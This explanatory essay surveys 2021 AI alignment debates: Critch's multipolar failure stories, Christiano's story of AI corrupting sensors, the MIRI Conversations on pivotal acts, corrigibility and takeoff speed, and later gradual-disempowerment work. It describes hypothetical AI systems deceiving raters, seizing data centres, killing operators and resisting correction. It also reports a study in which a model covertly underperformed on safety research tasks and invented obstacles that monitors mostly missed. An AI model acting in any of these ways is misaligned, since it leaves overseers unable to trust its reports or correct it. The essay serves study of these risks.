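# The Alignment Forum in 2021: the MIRI Conversations and Eliciting Latent Knowledge

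## What was the Alignment Forum, and how did its writers think AI could go wrong in spring 2021?

The AI Alignment Forum is a public website where researchers post and debate work on alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what the people it works for want. The team behind LessWrong, an older discussion site about reasoning and AI, built the forum and opened it in October 2018. It replaced a smaller site that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had maintained (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 after leaving the AI company OpenAI.

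Anyone could read the Alignment Forum, but its debates in 2021 took place within a small group. According to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), between 50 and 100 members could post without review. In the thread *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student described applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. From August 2021, outsiders could submit work to a queue and expect a decision within three days. Every post also appeared on LessWrong, and members could promote LessWrong posts to the forum.

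That circle shared a vocabulary. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects go from modest to world-changing, and it can be slow ("soft") or fast ("hard"). In a multipolar future, many powerful AI systems or their owners shape events, with no single one in charge. Alignment as defined above is also called intent alignment, or single-single alignment when one system serves one person or firm. Many researchers split alignment work into outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that rewards what people really want, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than another goal it picked up in training.

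### Critch's Production Web

Two stories of catastrophe appeared on the forum within a week of each other that spring. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, posted the first on 31 March. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) described several ways humanity could die out without any one person, company or machine causing it.

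A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a social process that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if one walker gets distracted, the rest carry on and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front picks the route, and it hardly matters who that is. Critch added that talking the whole group out of the restaurant can be easier than talking one member out of it. He suspected that some dangers from AI are similar, in that aligning or shutting down one system might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure that drives it.

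The main story, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that it soon does most of the managing. Firms that are slow to adopt it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry. The most automated firms trade mainly with each other because they close deals faster. Together they come to cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they can operate without outside input. Staff leave with generous severance packages. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Regulators cannot follow what the firms are doing, and board members cannot tell whether their own companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

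Critch retold the story with some of the roles changed. In version 1a, management is automated first and engineering follows. Version 1b reverses the order, starting with a coding assistant. In 1a the firms abandon human banks for digital currencies, whereas in 1c the banks automate themselves and keep the business. Governments also resist more in 1c. They demand detailed reports on spending, but countries with looser rules boom, and the strict ones relax their rules or become less important. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, and governments find that they could achieve one only through civil war. All three versions end in extinction, and all three involve the same competitive pressure to produce. Critch compared this pressure to a control loop that rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, including production by people.

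A fourth version, 1d, compresses events into little more than a year and replaces ordinary companies with programs that trade and sign contracts on their own. Critch's Flash War is faster still. Two countries use AI systems to watch each other's arsenals, and each promises all-out retaliation against an attack. The systems retaliate automatically in one variant, while human officers act on their output in the other. A false alarm kills everyone in both. Critch noted that better detectors would make such an accident rarer, but countries would still be deterring threats with threats.

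Critch meant this view to complement thinking about individual agents. He thought it was arguably necessary both to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction and to lower the competitive pressure or build ways for firms and states to cooperate. He also thought that technical researchers who worried about extinction had badly neglected the second approach. The weak point in the stories is the assumption that competitive pressure always prevails. One reader pointed out that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can revolt, but Critch's versions mostly leave out such friction. Changing who automates first shows that the outcome does not depend on which actors are involved, but not that the pressure is strong enough to produce it.

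### Christiano's corrupted sensors

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) on 7 April, some months after he wrote it. The story starts from a similar boom, in which machine learning runs factories, writes code, designs robots and invests money. For a while people understand what is going on. Then they lose the ability to judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so they judge by results: the shareholders get paid, the products sell, and the cities survive in war games.

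In the early failures, an AI adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report false earnings, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it still look good. Engineers can repair each of these. They penalise the adviser when the fraud comes to light months later, so that its successors learn to avoid anything people will eventually recognise as fraud. They also add satellites, cameras and audits of the auditors, and the systems learn to make sure that nothing will look wrong a year later either.

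The story is uncomfortable because the repairs work, but each one relies on more machinery that people do not understand. When anonymous drones begin to threaten cities, new surveillance and bookkeeping make their owners answerable, and the attacks stop, though nobody can say exactly how the rules operate. Stopping the whole system would mean falling behind China, and people are healthier and richer than before. Watchdog systems still give warnings, but investigators can no longer tell which ones are true. An auditor trained to reassure finds no problem, while one trained to be sceptical always finds a problem that it cannot demonstrate.

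In the end, the systems for detecting trouble fail, and no report shows it. Machines insert flaws into some sensors, destroy others too quickly for anyone to notice, and seize data centres and feed them images of good news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Everything is now perfect by the machines' measure. The problem of a model that has information that its sensor readings are false became the starting point of ARC's report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge that December.

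The "(outer)" in the title refers to the assumption that each machine in the story does what its training rewarded, which is to look for actions that people will approve of in hindsight. Once the machines control the evidence, people may approve of actions that go against their real interests. Christiano called this assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story. He expected failure to come sooner if systems instead picked up some other goal and behaved well only to gain power.

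In the story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the "10-20th percentile on each of those axes". He was rating each axis separately, so these figures don't give the probability that the story happens. He guessed it would take 3 to 30 years to get from a "kind of weird" world to the other side of the change. The story is set near the short end of that range, in keeping with his forecasts of gradual progress.

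### Misaligned firms or failed bargains?

The two stories look alike, but Critch and Christiano disagreed about why. Under Critch's post, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician associated with MIRI, objected that the management assistants do not pursue their owners' goals, which is ordinary misalignment and needs no new theory of many agents. Christiano pressed the same point with a series of questions, including why a company would maximise production if its systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate fully and invest efficiently, but would then spend the proceeds as its owners wished. An aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. If oxygen ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure it as they do to secure electricity.

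Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property, while he preferred to treat it as a quantity. He warned against rounding up, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 would stay 1. He then described how a well-aligned company could go wrong. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its course. Because the meetings slow the company down, the board tells the chief executive to act with fewer of them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach a deal that would let them all stop.

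For Christiano, a system that keeps its owners "locally happy" while drifting ever further from what they want was a central example of what alignment research exists to prevent. Another participant suggested that he and Critch were picturing different meetings. If a few people can fix the system in a couple of days, Critch's description of a slight misalignment that competition makes worse seems fair. If fixing it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, the system was badly misaligned from the start. Christiano's story describes the second situation, since its overseers keep checking for years and the checks stop working.

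The text of the Production Web supports Christiano's side of the argument better than Critch's. Critch wrote that the firms' true objectives were opaque parameters tuned to yield productive business practices, which amounts to saying that their systems are misaligned. He accepted the word "misaligned" and conceded that he should have written "bargaining failure" in more places. His case is stronger in his account of the board, because there the owners knowingly trade control for speed.

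Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that they would trade away that much. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion, and China had one of more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and governments already regulate companies and invade countries over smaller threats than extinction. An AI aligned well enough not to lie to its government would warn the leaders that they were about to die. Shulman thought reasonably good single-single alignment would remove a "supermajority of the risk".

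Critch replied that he saw at least a 10% chance of humanity going extinct this century because two or more cultures gradually gave up control over their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Another commenter defended the Flash War scenario by proposing a version in which AI advisers who are honest but bad at bargaining persuade their governments to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman doubted that governments would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so bad at forecasting disaster. The commenter was less skeptical, noting that leaders had delegated to overconfident military bureaucracies before.

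These arguments depended partly on how much a firm or a country loses by continuing to care about people. Christiano argued that it loses very little. In his example, everyone else saves 99% of their income, while one person saves 95% and spends the difference on human needs. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of the world has fallen by "about half".

A simple model is kinder to him than that. Let wealth grow at a rate proportional to the share of income saved. When the economy has grown by a factor G, the lower saver's wealth has grown by G^(0.95/0.99), so the person's share of the total has been multiplied by

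G^(0.95/0.99 − 1).

For G = 10,000 this is about 0.69, so the lower saver keeps about 69% of its original share. Growth would have to be roughly 28 million-fold to halve that original share. The result depends on the cost of supporting people being low. A group that saved only 50% would keep about 1% of its original share after the same 10,000-fold growth. Christiano thought safety and the current quality of life would cost little in such a rich economy, and he noted that taxes usually move money from high savers to low ones.

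Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans was tiny, but he worried about the early stages. He imagined a faction in one culture that cares only about power and makes its industry faster. A rival culture then copies the faction to keep up. Because the faction and its copy share one simple goal, they cooperate with each other better than the two human societies do. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He objected that an American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition would select against the cooperation that Critch's scenario required. Critch suggested that two firms could agree on lower prices for each other if both gained. But he gave no worked example of such firms overwhelming their owners, and the savings arithmetic holds unless someone provides one.

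They also differed over what young researchers should work on. Critch expected technology companies to pay for alignment out of self-interest, so he wanted young researchers to study bargaining and cooperation. Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story try and fail to make their systems do what they want. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised both stories in his newsletter, judged that fixing either alignment or coordination would make both stories implausible, and Critch agreed. Shah leaned slightly towards alignment as the better use of technical effort.

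### Gradual disempowerment

Critch developed the idea further, and his estimate rose. By 2024 he saw a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI after its invention and die out as a result. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) quoted that figure and set out the idea most fully. They also explained why institutions serve people at all, which the Production Web had not done.

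Kulveit and colleagues argued that institutions serve people largely because they need them. Labour receives about 60% of American national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so an economy that ignored human wants would fail. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Harmful ideologies used to weaken the communities that held them, which limited the damage. Voting and boycotts help too, but the researchers gave more weight to institutions' dependence on people, which nobody has ever seen removed. That dependence would end if AI did the work. They compared the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens.

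Fixing one problem can also worsen another. If a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence or, in the severe outcome, be unable to secure land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues held that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this gradual loss of influence.

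The objections of 2021 came back almost unchanged. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter doubted that the failure could happen if single-single alignment were solved with little overhead, and cited Kosoy's and Christiano's old replies. Another was torn, because people who see trouble coming can ask an aligned AI what to do about it, but an AI that satisfies their preferences will not make them wise. If someone would rather not question a cherished belief, the AI may leave that belief alone, and the person may be harmed as a result. This is a better argument for Critch's side than most of those he made himself, because it shows how a system's owners could end up badly even if the system were aligned.

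A longer critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), disputed the economics. It argued that when wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, they could be copied cheaply, which would push their pay down, and governments could tax the rest. On this view most people might well lose power, but to a small human elite. The critic saw no reason why the dozens of people running the leading states and companies, with truthful AI advisers, would compete until they too lost control. He or she guessed that this was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A reply on LessWrong argued that much depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its developer wants and approves of may still contribute to humanity's loss of power, whereas one that does what all humanity would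 want on reflection has solved the problem by definition.

The critique also includes the best argument against its own position. It describes a scenario in which about 20 companies in several rival blocs sell AI that flatters its users and plays down distant risks. Buyers prefer this AI, adopt beliefs that excuse their choice, and dismiss the minority who use more truthful systems. Honest advice is available, but few people take it. Shulman's 2021 argument depends on leaders asking for the truth and acting on it, and this scenario gives a reason to doubt that they would, even if no AI seeks power.

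In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objected on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People act on what they believe is coming, as depositors do when a rumour starts a run on a sound bank, so expecting powerful AI could itself set off conflict that slows, splits or reverses its spread. Critch's version 1c does include citizens who demand a shutdown, and Kulveit and colleagues had asked why people would not notice and coordinate. They answered that firms would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. Jedlička gives historical reasons to expect more resistance than these accounts describe, but does not estimate how often it would succeed.

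## Why did Yudkowsky think alignment was so hard, and what did Ngo and Shah reply?

In Christiano's spring story, alignment is only somewhat harder than he expected. Yudkowsky thought it was far harder, and he argued about it with more hopeful researchers in a series of online chats called the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. The chats ran from 5 September to 27 November, according to MIRI's index. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, took part in the first sessions, which Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Shah, whose newsletter had covered both spring stories, joined the last discussion in the series.

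Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the logs and posted them as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The editors fixed typos and moved a few messages but changed little else. The first logs came out in November 2021. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last ones, and a public question session followed on 2 March.

Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarise the first log by naming his "main" argument. He said that different people get stuck on different points, so he tells them different things. The logs therefore record his answers to particular objections rather than a complete case.

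### Rival builders and the pivotal act

Shortly before the series began, Yudkowsky took questions from an anonymous group. MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and blamed technical difficulty more than poor coordination. He imagined DeepMind building AGI first and holding back. Within about two years, other companies, spy agencies and hobbyists would have built or stolen their own. If the first three groups refrained from running it at lethal strength, the fourth would go ahead.

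One participant asked whether public fear could slow the research. Yudkowsky replied that it might delay the research by three months or two years, but that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Another participant pointed out that public hostility had delayed human genetic engineering by much more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the hostility had also blocked the good uses and driven the work abroad. At Critch's prompting, he added a preface warning that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible will not attempt it.

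Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion started from the same picture of rival builders. Yudkowsky expected a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups had AGI. During that time, one of them would have to use its system to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. He called this a pivotal act. To illustrate how much power it would take, he used a stand-in example: building self-replicating machines the size of molecules and having them melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. He said he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not name it because it was just as far outside acceptable politics.

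Ngo suggested milder acts. An AI could help monitor AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without fearing a secret race, or it could produce evidence of danger that frightened leaders into stopping. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept monitoring strict enough to work. He also argued that an AI that could reliably change leaders' minds would be skilled at manipulating people, and he considered that about the worst ability to try to align.

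If governments can hold rivals back for a decade, nobody needs an AI that can redesign the world in a few months, and a weaker system that speeds up research may be enough. Ngo remarked that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". Yudkowsky did not derive his two-year limit, and Shulman's argument from the spring, that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, counts directly against it. Even so, Ngo wrote afterwards that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way to Yudkowsky's position, mainly because of the arguments about how hard coordination would be.

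### Why a strong plan resists correction

Yudkowsky's next premise was that any AI able to carry out such an act must be good at what he called consequentialism. In these debates, the word means searching through possible actions, predicting where each one leads, and choosing those whose outcomes score highest. It doesn't refer to the ethical theory of the same name.

He held that the danger lies in this search, not in anything like a personality. He illustrated this with a time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind, but its outputs would still include ways of killing its builders if that led to more paperclips, because the link between their deaths and extra paperclips is a fact about the world.

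Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be somewhat safer, but he thought it was one line of code away from the dangerous version, because someone could enter the real world as the hypothetical situation. He also thought people would be unable to check a plan for building molecular machines before following it. Ngo then wondered whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its thinking on the task and 1% on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky answered that if a system designing molecular machines spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, it would kill them.

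Soares explained why correcting an AI is difficult with an analogy that Yudkowsky approved of. A plan that steers history to one narrow outcome has to cope with obstacles, as a laser aimed at a distant target must refocus in fog and adjust for mirrors. Shutting an AI down is like putting fog in the laser's path, and giving it a new goal is like putting a mirror there. People want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create.

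The mathematical idea behind this is coherence. Suppose someone swaps five apples for an item, the item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples. That person has lost an apple and gained nothing. Theorems in decision theory show that an agent which never wastes resources in this way behaves as if it were maximising a single score, called its utility. Training that removes waste should therefore push a system towards such behaviour. As Soares noted, the theorems do not determine what the score measures.

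MIRI called the property that would solve this problem corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets its makers fix it or switch it off after they have built it wrongly. MIRI's researchers had tried to write a utility function for an AI that would accept a shutdown without also trying to cause one. People at MIRI's workshops spent days on proposals, and others found a fault in each. Soares said they had hoped to show that the conflict with coherence was superficial, and had failed. That is a reason for concern, but a small group's failure to find a design is weak evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky said many times that he was describing what would happen by default, not what was impossible.

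Shah and Yudkowsky discussed one proposed solution, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to maximise what a person values but starts out unsure what that is, so it asks questions and avoids steps it cannot undo. Yudkowsky objected that the AI stops listening once it has learned enough. If its designers chose the wrong rule for learning from people, it would confidently pursue the wrong thing and refuse correction. Shah accepted that the design was not corrigible in this sense. He maintained that a coherent planner could still have the goal of finding out what people want, and Yudkowsky agreed. They disagreed about how likely anyone was to get that goal into a real system.

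Ngo had a broader complaint, which he and Yudkowsky discussed in their second log. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about AI that rapidly improves itself. AI had since advanced a long way simply because people gave it more computing power. Ngo thought consequentialism could mislead in the same way as self-improvement, because it is a powerful idea that is little help in understanding the period before it fully applies. Yudkowsky admitted he had missed the duller route to progress, but denied that this made his claims about self-improvement false.

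Ngo later asked for predictions that the theory had made in advance, to help him judge whether it was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that nobody judges probability theory or calculus that way, because they are tools and not claims about nature. This defends the theorems but leaves Ngo's question open, because the claim that training will produce systems resembling the theorems' ideal agent is about nature and needs empirical evidence.

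### Proving theorems without goals

Ngo thought an AI could understand a great deal and have few goals. He argued that people seek power partly because their ancestors had to survive and compete for status, whereas a neural network trained on mathematics has no such history. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could already do some reasoning while showing little sign of goals. In Ngo's most concrete counterexample, one system sets mathematics problems and another solves them until the solver is far better than any human at proofs, yet has no goals in the outside world.

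Yudkowsky replied that nobody can train a system to drive red cars well without also making it nearly able to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. He thought proving theorems and manipulating people were related in a similar way, since human brains that evolved to chip stone axes and outwit rivals can also do mathematics. Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because people who do not know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any thinking creature to both see and hear.

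Yudkowsky also made a substantial concession. Suppose aliens promised to save the world in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement in number theory. Yudkowsky thought it plausible, though not certain, that a "shallow" AI could find one. It would memorise huge numbers of proof patterns through self-play and search very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world. Ngo said he had in mind a system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do, which the concession did not cover.

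AI now proves major open theorems, but mostly with systems unlike the one they discussed. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes the closest match, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by searching for computer-checkable proofs of tens of millions of statements. More recent results have come from general-purpose models working as agents. In December 2026, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of agents did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

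These proofs show that AI can do research mathematics without first trying to take over the world, as Ngo expected. But the companies did not confine these systems to mathematics, so we still don't know whether a system that was confined to it could get that far. Yudkowsky had predicted that the easiest route to a strong ability would be a general one, which was true in this case. The evidence for his claim about cars is weaker. Gemini learned from text and code on every subject, so its breadth may come from that training rather than from skill in one field carrying over to others.

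Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed Yudkowsky's suspicion that "Stack More Layers", a nickname for making the same kind of neural network ever larger, would not "alone" produce a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. He noted that DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero could search further ahead when given more computing power, and that GPT-3 had no comparable setting. In a November discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky also doubted that models trained on text would ever write out reasoning that led to interesting new designs. Shah thought they could, though perhaps too slowly to compete, and expected researchers to find a way for models to think longer about harder problems.

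Researchers did find one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) took a language model trained on text and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model earned rewards mainly for correct answers to problems that a program could check. It began to write much longer chains of reasoning, and its score on a US mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. Developers also gave models tools, such as the ability to run code, and had them work in teams. OpenAI trained its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra with reinforcement learning too.

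Nobody has properly tested whether scale alone would have been enough, because developers added so much besides scale. Yudkowsky was right that something like MuZero's dial would matter, but wrong to doubt that written reasoning could supply it, and Shah's forecast was more accurate. Yudkowsky had allowed that a small change of architecture might alter his view, but DeepSeek's gain came from changing the training, not the architecture.

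### Could AI do the alignment research?

Ngo hoped that AI would do much of the alignment research before any system became dangerous. In the first log, he and Yudkowsky compared that work with proving theorems. Yudkowsky said that a computer can check a proof, while people have to understand and judge a piece of science. He added that a scientist forms hypotheses about the real world and plans experiments, which means choosing actions for their effects. Alignment research would also require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered this more dangerous than designing molecular machines, so he thought a group able to do it safely should carry out some other pivotal act first.

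Ngo suggested limiting what the AI could do. If training covered only experiments that lasted hours or days, the AI might lose track of its aims when left running for a month. Yudkowsky agreed that such limits were worth using but did not trust them to hold. He recalled Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (pieces of text) that then handled about 4,000.

Yudkowsky and Ngo came closer to agreement about weaker systems. Yudkowsky thought that an AGI with the ability of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo replied that evolution had hardly prepared human brains for science, so it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein's level in science than one that reaches that level in conquest.

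Yudkowsky complained that optimists never said what a safe AI assistant would actually do, so Shah gave him examples. One assistant could label the parts of a neural network in words people understand. Another could rewrite the network as readable code. A third could search for inputs that make a model behave badly, for developers to train it on. Yudkowsky said he had plenty of similar ideas, and that testing 60 of them might yield three that worked, at the usual success rate of 5%. But he expected better tools for reading networks to give only stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill people, not a way to change the plan. Shah pointed out that his third example did change the system, though he granted that Yudkowsky would see it as one more training trick. He concluded that they disagreed about how hard the underlying problem was.

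They did not discuss an assistant that quietly does the work badly, but this has since happened. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

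The result weakens Ngo's plan because it shows that a model capable of safety research can hold back without telling anyone. A laboratory that relies on such a model needs an independent way to find out how well it could have done. The result is much less serious than what Yudkowsky feared, though, since nothing in the experiment suggests an attempt to gain power. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and judged that an open refusal would often have been right. The model still completed some of the safety work, so the study does not show that AI is useless for it.

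### Would good behaviour last as systems grow stronger?

Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful plans require consequentialist reasoning, but doubted that the reasoning would be aimed at something terrible. They discussed an imagined successor to MuZero that had learned from games, text and robots. Its makers would train it further by having people rate its replies to emails and tweets while it was still too weak to harm or fool them, then hope that its good behaviour carried over to more powerful work. Shah claimed only that this approach was not almost certain to fail, not that it was safe.

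Yudkowsky answered, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." Soares argued that the two would differ because every problem an AI trains on rewards good planning, so training reinforces it repeatedly. Human values, he said, are not built into the problems in this way and have no simple boundary. Shah replied that internet text contains a great deal about human values and that human ratings are fairly close to those values, so a capable model might already understand the right concepts. Training would then only have to connect the model's behaviour to them.

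Shah felt that whenever he asked why an AI would have a bad goal, Yudkowsky instead explained how dangerous it would be if it had one. Yudkowsky also saw that the question had gone unanswered, and added two answers to the log in February 2022. One drew on evolution. Natural selection favoured humans purely for passing on their genes, yet they ended up building Moon rockets with little thought for how many descendants they would have. They became capable of things far outside the conditions they evolved in without staying committed to the objective they were selected for.

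His other answer was that alignment could fail even if training worked perfectly. People make systematic mistakes when they rate things, so an AI that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn those mistakes as part of its goal. It could then raise its score by deceiving the raters or seizing control of the rating system. Christiano had described much the same problem in the spring, using the example of corrupted sensors.

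The two answers cover both the case where training misses its target and the case where it hits a target that is itself fatal, but neither shows that disaster is nearly certain. The evolutionary argument rests on a single case, and Ngo had already noted a relevant difference. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to attach their desires to, whereas a modern language model has some grasp of human values before anyone rates its answers. The argument about ratings is stronger, but it assumes that raters will stay as easy to fool as they are now. Shah proposed to help them by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge and expose the flaws in each other's plans. Yudkowsky asked what the judge should do if each AI said the other's plan was murderous. Shah expected the debate to produce a chain of reasons that people could follow, but Yudkowsky did not believe that such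 a system could ever design anything powerful enough to matter.

Shah came to suspect that the real disagreement was about how much people can learn from weaker systems. Everyone accepted that a failure with an uncontrollable superintelligence would be final, but Shah thought experiments on systems that people can still control would provide useful guidance before then. Yudkowsky replied that people do learn something from early failures, but not enough. When the 1956 Dartmouth researchers failed to create strong AI over a summer, they learned that the task was harder than they had hoped, but not how to do it by 1957. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra has so far been similar. The company caught a problem with the model while it could still study it, and traced the problem's growth to the reinforcement learning stage, but did not find the exact cause.

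## Would AI progress be gradual or sudden, and who has been right so far?

Shah hoped to learn from weaker AI systems before anyone built a dangerous one. The time available for that depends on how quickly AI progresses from weaker systems to dangerous ones. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this speed in several of the 2021 conversations, often with Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Christiano expected years of visibly accelerating change before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky expected the economy to look much as usual until very near that point.

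### Doubling the world economy

Christiano had made his case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a commentary on it, and Christiano then joined him for a debate. They published the commentary and debate together (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

In the essay, Christiano made a testable prediction that the world economy would complete a doubling over four years before it first doubled within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that he also expected an 8-year doubling before a 2-year one. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

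His economic argument was that if a group could raise some sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, another group could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the world, and would have made enormous profits. Christiano also expected AI to speed up AI research gradually. At some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone. That pace would double perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. Because AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, he expected the first doublings to take something like a year, not a few weeks. He saw no missing ingredient in GPT-3 and expected larger models to improve steadily until they reached human level.

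Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. One reason was that AI self-improvement may have a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, if each fission triggers 0.999 others on average, the reaction fades, and at 1.001 it grows without limit. He agreed that an AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it, but thought the gap might be a month or an hour. His other reason was regulation. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it, and an AI that could build houses would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. Christiano replied that housing and healthcare hardly mattered to his forecast. He thought production of factories, robots, chips and solar panels could grow quickly, and he doubted that every country would forbid it.

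On 21 September, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI capable of runaway self-improvement in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need was falling smoothly, perhaps halving each year, while Yudkowsky did not expect a smooth trend. Halving each year would put about 13 years between the two systems, though Christiano expected the pace to pick up as AI took over the research.

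### Chimpanzees, aeroplanes and Go

Yudkowsky's favourite example of sudden progress was human evolution. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting animals for usefulness. A quantity can jump when nobody is trying to improve it, he argued, but companies will try to make every AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because it shows that AI might develop differently but not that it will develop smoothly.

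They then discussed brains. Christiano thought humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains are three to four times as heavy as ours, had not become as clever, and concluded that our ancestors must have had better algorithms. When Cotra pressed him, he said his view did not require a major algorithmic advance between chimpanzees and humans, only one at some point after the dinosaurs. This concession helps Christiano, because it means the advance from chimpanzees to humans could have come mostly from scaling. That advance still changed the planet, however, as Yudkowsky had originally argued.

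Both sides used the Wright brothers' aeroplane as an example. Yudkowsky argued that earlier machines did not fly and then one did, and that nobody could have predicted the day from trends in transport. When he and Christiano returned to the example in a later session with Cotra, she spoke for Christiano's view. She said that the first aeroplane barely mattered to travellers, and that aircraft became important only after decades of investment. In her comparison, AI's equivalent of the first flight had already happened, with systems such as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. Yudkowsky thought the equivalent would be AGI itself.

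Christiano accepted nuclear weapons as the closest precedent for the jump Yudkowsky had in mind, and kept asking for another example. Even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Shulman added that it would be a separate and unlikely coincidence for an unprecedented leap in algorithms to arrive just as AI was starting to speed up its own development.

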